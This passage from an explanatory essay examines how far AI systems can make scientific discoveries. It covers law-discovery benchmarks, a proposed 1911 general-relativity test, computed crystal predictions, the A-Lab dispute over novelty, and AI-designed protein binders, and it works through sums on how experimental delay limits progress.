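Yu and colleagues then made agents record every hypothesis and recheck each one against all the experiments so far. With the same limit on experiments, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9 per cent relative to the best alternative method. In DiscoverPhysics, where agents watch particles move in a world with unfamiliar physics, it cut prediction error by up to 94.1 per cent. Without this record, the agents had collected useful evidence but failed to use it.

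In these benchmarks an agent discovers something it didn't know, but the designers wrote each altered law into the simulator. A high score is therefore evidence that the agent is skilled at discovery, but not that it can find a law its simulator leaves out. That skill is still relevant to general ability, because an agent that learns in such worlds to design experiments and abandon bad hypotheses might do the same in a laboratory. Success in an artificial world doesn't prove that it would.

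*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench also gives agents the relevant variables for each task, which scientists usually have to identify themselves. Someone studying the weakening ice on a lake might measure temperature and snow depth for weeks before thinking to count how many people had walked across.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a less guided test in a simulated room with three balls and a grey tile. One version of the room has ordinary physics, and fourteen others each change one law. In the ordinary version, the tile does nothing and the balls keep their colours, but an agent can't assume this in the others. The ordinary version also tests whether an agent reports a strange law because it expects one. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, lets researchers control how much an agent is told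 beforehand, which helps them separate what it finds from what it already knew.

### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing an AI on a real law by training it on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system that passed would have artificial general intelligence. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports his view that the systems of the time solved only existing problems and did not generate scientific hypotheses of the calibre of general relativity. He has since shortened his forecast for artificial general intelligence to two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis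 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

The test avoids the main weakness of NewtonBench, because nobody who wrote the training texts knew the answer. Unlike a simulator built from the accepted physics of 1911, the texts would include measurements that contradict Newton's law of gravity, such as those of Mercury's orbit. Success would show that a model can use evidence collected in the real world to find a law that isn't in its training texts.

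Some developers have trained language models only on old texts. In late 2025 a group including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cut-offs as early as 1913. The group wanted to study how people of the past wrote and thought, not to make discoveries in physics. The models have 4 billion parameters and learned from 80 billion tokens, or word fragments. Qwen3, the modern family whose design they borrow, learned from about 36 trillion, or 450 times as many. A model with a 1911 cut-off might therefore fail Hassabis's test, whatever its capacity for original thought, because it had too little text to learn to reason competently.

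Success would be hard to interpret too, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. A book from 1890 may survive only as a 1965 edition with a new introduction, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Later knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers usually teach the model to hold a conversation, often using examples written by a modern model. Developers can check for leaks by asking about later events such as the First World War, but a model with no knowledge of the war might still have been trained on a sentence about curved space.

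The examiners could also give the answer away. Asking whether matter might bend space and time supplies the central idea of general relativity. If a researcher has a model generate ten thousand theories and recognises general relativity among them, the researcher has picked out the right one. A fair test would require the model to choose its own best theory and defend it using only what was known by 1911.

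How much the model would have to add depends on the exact cut-off. By 1911 mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time, and Loránd Eötvös had shown very precisely that gravity accelerates different materials equally. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that started him towards general relativity, that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, so a cut-off in 1906 would make the test much harder.

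There was little evidence that Newton's law of gravity was wrong, and it didn't point to Einstein's theory in particular. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016 could account for Mercury's orbit. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to reach his theory by finding patterns in observations, and that he could not have deduced its axioms because they were the premises. Zahavy thinks language models can handle the deductions but are structurally incapable of the creative "jump" to new axioms.

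Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a commentary on a version of the test with a 1901 cut-off, makes a similar argument about special relativity. It grants that the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's fixed speed of light was already on record. But Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up absolute time, and according to the commentary, a model trained on the old physics would keep looking for solutions that preserve absolute time. The old texts were less uniform than this suggests, since Henri Poincaré had questioned in print in 1898 what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. A model would still have to recognise that this doubt mattered more than hundreds of others.

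Neither argument can replace running the test. The strange code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also makes it risky to claim that language models can't produce new ideas. In mathematics, though, a proof can show that an idea works without any new observations.

Zahavy suggests that physically consistent world models could give an AI the sensory experience it needs for such a jump. A simulator might well help with the first step. In a program that contains only Newton's laws, a person inside a falling lift floats, so an agent could notice that free fall cancels gravity. But the agent couldn't learn from that program how much gravity bends light. In 1911 Einstein used the free-fall idea to calculate that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory of 1915 gives about twice as much. A model couldn't have learned which figure was right from anything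 written by 1911, because nobody measured the bending until the solar eclipse of 1919.

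## Discovery that depends on experiments in the world

In chemistry and biology, a program can propose thousands of materials or proteins that nobody has made, and a laboratory can start making and testing the most promising ones within weeks. These experiments test what simulation adds to discovery more directly than a benchmark with altered laws does, because nobody knows the answers beforehand.

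### Crystals predicted by calculation

In November 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals are stable, along with a list of about 2.2 million new ones. A crystal is stable in this sense if its atoms can't lower their energy by regrouping into other substances.

Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound AB, whose energy is 100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom lower than that of the separate elements. The atoms in a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture, with half of them in AB and half left over as pure A. The mixture's energy would be 50 meV per atom below that of the separate elements. If A₃B's energy is 60 meV per atom below, it is lower than the mixture's and A₃B should be stable. If it is only 40 below, A₃B should break up into that mixture. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy mixtures and compounds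 the *convex hull*.

These energies come from density functional theory, which takes less computation than an exact quantum calculation but is still too slow to run on every conceivable crystal. GNoME therefore estimated the energies first, density functional theory calculations tested the promising candidates, and the results became training data for the next round. According to Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), GNoME trained on crystals with up to four elements and went on to find some with five and six, which Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind said had been difficult for human scientists. The network went beyond its training examples, but the loop checked its predictions by calculation and took no measurements, so it could only work out what density functional theory implies.

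Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), chemists who examined the predicted crystals in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic chemistry, compares the millions of predicted structures with the several hundred that laboratories had made. Much of that gap exists because chemists have tried to make so few of the structures, so it is weak evidence of how many predictions are wrong.

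### Disorder and temperature

A calculation of this kind starts from a list of atoms and their positions. In many real crystals, two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium can in a blend of their chlorides. The method handles these *disordered* crystals badly because it has to assign a single element to each position. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals have some disorder of this sort. The databases of predicted crystals compute their hulls from ordered structures only.

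They also compute them at absolute zero. At higher temperatures a material settles into the state with the lowest free energy,

F = E − TS,

where E is its energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, which grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. If equal amounts of two elements share a set of sites at random, the mixing lowers F by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV.

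Hf₂MoIr is a predicted compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. Molybdenum and iridium occupy half the sites, and mixing them at random lowers the free energy by about 38 meV per atom at 1,000 °C. The ordered crystal is stable at that temperature only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that. At absolute zero, random mixing has no such effect, so the ordered crystal is stable even if ordering lowers the energy only slightly. When Di Gianluca and colleagues made the alloy and kept it at 1,000 °C for a week, the molybdenum and iridium were still mixed. The ordered form may be stable at lower temperatures, but there the atoms move too slowly to form it.

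Physicists have understood entropy since the nineteenth century, but the databases leave it out of their simulations because including it for millions of candidates would take too much computation.

### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, uses robots to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The corrected version gives 36 out of 57 and no longer describes the compounds as new to science.

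The researchers picked targets on or very near the hull. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray machine measured the result. X-rays scatter off a crystal at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each substance produces its own pattern of peaks. Neural networks used these patterns to identify what was in the sample, and if the target made up no more than half the sample, a program chose another recipe.

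That program learned from failures. For one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the ingredients first formed two intermediate compounds. Turning these into the target released only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the last step well. The program found a route through a different intermediate, for which the last step released 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent. But 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes based on the literature and needed no such learning.

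Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the lab had probably made a known disordered compound and mistaken it for the predicted ordered one. For example, the predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ would give an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the sample's pattern lacks that peak and matches a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

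Leeman and colleagues accepted three of the syntheses as correct, but other groups had reported those compounds between 2021 and 2023. Leeman and colleagues add that this reflects well on GNoME, because its snapshot of known crystals dates from 2021 and other laboratories had since made some of the compounds it predicted.

The A-Lab's mistake matters for any plan to correct a simulator by experiment. The lab's measurements were real, but the reference pattern for each target came from the same computed, ordered structure that had put the target on the list. The check therefore left out the same possibilities as the simulator. A laboratory test can expose a gap in a simulator only if the person or program interpreting the result considers explanations that the simulator leaves out.

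The A-Lab's developers at first conceded that it fell short of human standards, but defended it as a quick way to show that a substance can be made. In their formal 2026 correction, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

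This settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, but it is less clear what the A-Lab actually made. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, which removes some of the disagreement, and it maintains that none of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target. Leeman and colleagues had fitted many of them with known compounds, though they used data traced from the published graphs, which is cruder than the original data.

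### Thirty-four more predictions

Di Gianluca's group at the University of Florida used a stricter standard, counting a prediction as successful only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable and melted the ingredients together in an electric arc.

| What formed | Number of targets |
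|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Some other disordered alloy | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the researchers could not identify | 4 |

Three of the 34 met the standard: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The databases also conflict with one another. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

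Three simple filters would have helped a great deal. Eleven targets lay below the hull in one of the databases, had a low predicted chance of disorder and passed a check that the crystal's own vibrations wouldn't pull it apart. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered structure at the right composition, and none of the other 23 targets did. The group identified the filters from the same 34 results, so the success rate may well be lower on new targets. The disorder prediction came from a neural network trained on compounds that chemists had already made, so past experiments supplied some of the information that the quantum calculation lacks.

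Success also depends heavily on the kind of chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. Experiments also don't always show whether a prediction was right. Two of the Florida alloys contain iron and cobalt, whose atoms differ by one electron, so X-rays barely distinguish them. Either prediction may have succeeded, because the peaks that would reveal the predicted order have at most 0.04 per cent of the strongest peak's intensity.

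### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can attach to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the language model GPT-6.2 designed proteins from scratch. The model received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a small new protein should attach, and wrote code that generated suitable shapes. The company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

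Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports 18 hits for one target, the immune protein IL-17A, but only one for another. It also reports that a specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and that other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. The 11 per cent is therefore the success rate of the whole pipeline. It also depends on how strictly the team filtered the candidates, since a shorter list of more promising ones would have had a higher success rate. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher rates.

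In a second experiment, the model wrote the sequences itself. For known small binding proteins, its new sequences bound in 75 of 88 cases for one target and 8 of 59 for another. For three shapes with no precedent, 14 of 107 proteins bound. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce their training data here instead of having learned how proteins work. OpenAI points out that for one of the new shapes, the model proposed two sequences that differ at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The results for new shapes are better evidence of design, because a model could do well on known binders by recalling related proteins.

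Showing that a protein binds is also only a first step. A protein can attach to its target without changing the target's activity, as Kasanmascheff notes, and a drug developer would also need to know how stable and selective the protein is. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study in the field state whether it reports a design, something made, a measured property or a confirmed claim. The minibinders have reached the third stage, a measured property.

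OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* had already explained why such work needs a laboratory. It says that computer-only evaluations of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean the protein is more useful in reality.

### Predict, test and update

In each of these projects, a model or simulator predicts how candidates will behave, and a laboratory tests some of them. A person or an automated system then makes a change based on how the predictions compare with the test results, and what gets changed matters a good deal.

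The A-Lab's program used experimental results to choose its next recipe. Without human help, it recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and skipped recipes whose outcome it could infer from them. But the results did not change the computed energies it used to make its choices.

People had to change those energies. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. The calculations put LaMnO₃ at 120 meV per atom above the hull, which should make it highly unstable, yet chemists make it routinely. Correcting its energy would also remove La₅Mn₅O₁₆ from the list of stable compounds, which would explain the failures. The researchers traced another failed target, YbMoO₄, to a poor approximation for ytterbium in the database. A failed experiment can thus show where a simulator is wrong, much as real trials do for engineers who rebuild a robot's simulator, but here chemists had to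 work out the cause.

Language models now do some of the updating. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to look for cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The model designed experiments, received the results and designed the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein had fallen by 40 per cent. Periodic Labs, which Cubuk co-founded in 2025, and Lila Sciences are building their own laboratories so that AI systems can learn from experience, as Silver and Sutton urged. Di Gianluca's group used Anthropic's Claude to write analysis code and fit X-ray patterns, but the researchers chose the final structure and interpretation themselves.

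Those choices are the hardest part to hand over. Leeman and colleagues had to compare 43 samples to see that most of the errors came from leaving out disorder. A program that could only adjust the energies of ordered crystals might have fitted each result separately and never proposed that atoms share sites.

### Two sums about delay

Suppose that one cycle of predicting and testing takes one day of simulation and 30 days of experiment. A year then allows 365/31, or about 11.8, cycles. If the simulation runs 100 times faster, a cycle takes 30.01 days and a year allows about 12.2, an increase of about 3 per cent. An instantaneous simulation would also allow about 12.2. Keeping the one-day simulation but halving the experiment to 15 days would allow about 22.8.

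An AI system that thinks much faster than people meets the same limit. If it does in minutes what took a research team a day, but still needs the 30 days of laboratory work, it will complete very few extra cycles.

More accurate predictions can matter far more than faster ones. If a fraction p of candidates succeeds, a laboratory needs 1/p tests per success on average. If better simulation raised p from 1 per cent to 11 per cent, the average would fall from 100 tests to about 9. For a laboratory that tested one candidate per cycle, the average wait for a success would fall from eight and a half years to about nine months. The 11 per cent is close to OpenAI's success rate for proteins, but the 1 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 produced an improvement of that size.

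Larger improvements have happened, though. In *How to Design Antibodies*, Naughton writes that scientists used to screen billions of candidates to find a handful that bound tightly. Since the design program BindCraft was released in 2024, a few tens of attempts have been enough for many targets. Those gains came from software built on AlphaFold 2, which was trained on decades of laboratory measurements of protein structures.

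The two sums are connected, because extra speed can sometimes be used to improve accuracy. A simulator that runs 100 times faster can screen 100 times as many candidates in a day, or examine each one more thoroughly. NVIDIA's *Designing Protein Binders Using the Generative Model Proteina-Complexa* reports that using more computing time to search for and refine designs improved the binders, both in laboratory tests and on computed measures.

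This works only if the simulator ranks candidates roughly correctly. Among a million crystals, those with the lowest computed energies will include many whose energies were underestimated, and a wider search finds more of these. One database lists Ti₂Pt₈Ge at 45 meV per atom below the hull, while another lists it at 103 meV per atom above. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make it, but it didn't form.

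Laboratories can also get more results from each cycle by running tests in parallel. The A-Lab has four furnaces that hold up to eight samples each, and it tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, although every sample spent hours in a furnace. Many more protein-binding tests can run at once. In March 2026 Manifold Bio announced that it had tested a million designs from NVIDIA's model against 127 targets in one experiment, and had found binders for 68 per cent of the targets. That is almost 8,000 designs per target, so the success rate per design could still be very low.

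The second sum matters less when a laboratory can test candidates in parallel. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs about 230 candidates if 1 per cent of them work, and 20 if 11 per cent do. If it can test 230 at once, it will probably succeed in one cycle either way, and better simulation saves materials more than time. If each candidate needs its own arc melting and a week in a furnace, or a trial in patients, the difference between 20 and 230 may determine whether anyone attempts the project.

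Choosing experiments better loosens the limit further. Using its record of reactions, the A-Lab could rule out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes for a target. The saving can be much larger. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a bacterium. A laboratory can number the chemicals from 0 to 1,023 in binary and prepare ten mixtures, one for each binary digit, each containing every chemical whose number has a 1 in that place. It can then identify the right chemical, because the mixtures that kill the bacterium correspond to the 1s in its number. This takes ten tests, all in the same cycle, instead of about a thousand, provided that the chemicals don't interfere with one another.

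Neither method helps much when every experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten such steps at 30 days each take 300 days, however many robots are available. Some processes are also inherently slow. Finding out whether a drug slows a disease over two years takes two years, unless some earlier measurement, such as a protein level in the blood, reliably predicts the outcome. A simulator might help identify such a measurement, but researchers still have to follow patients for the full two years at least once to check that it predicts the outcome.
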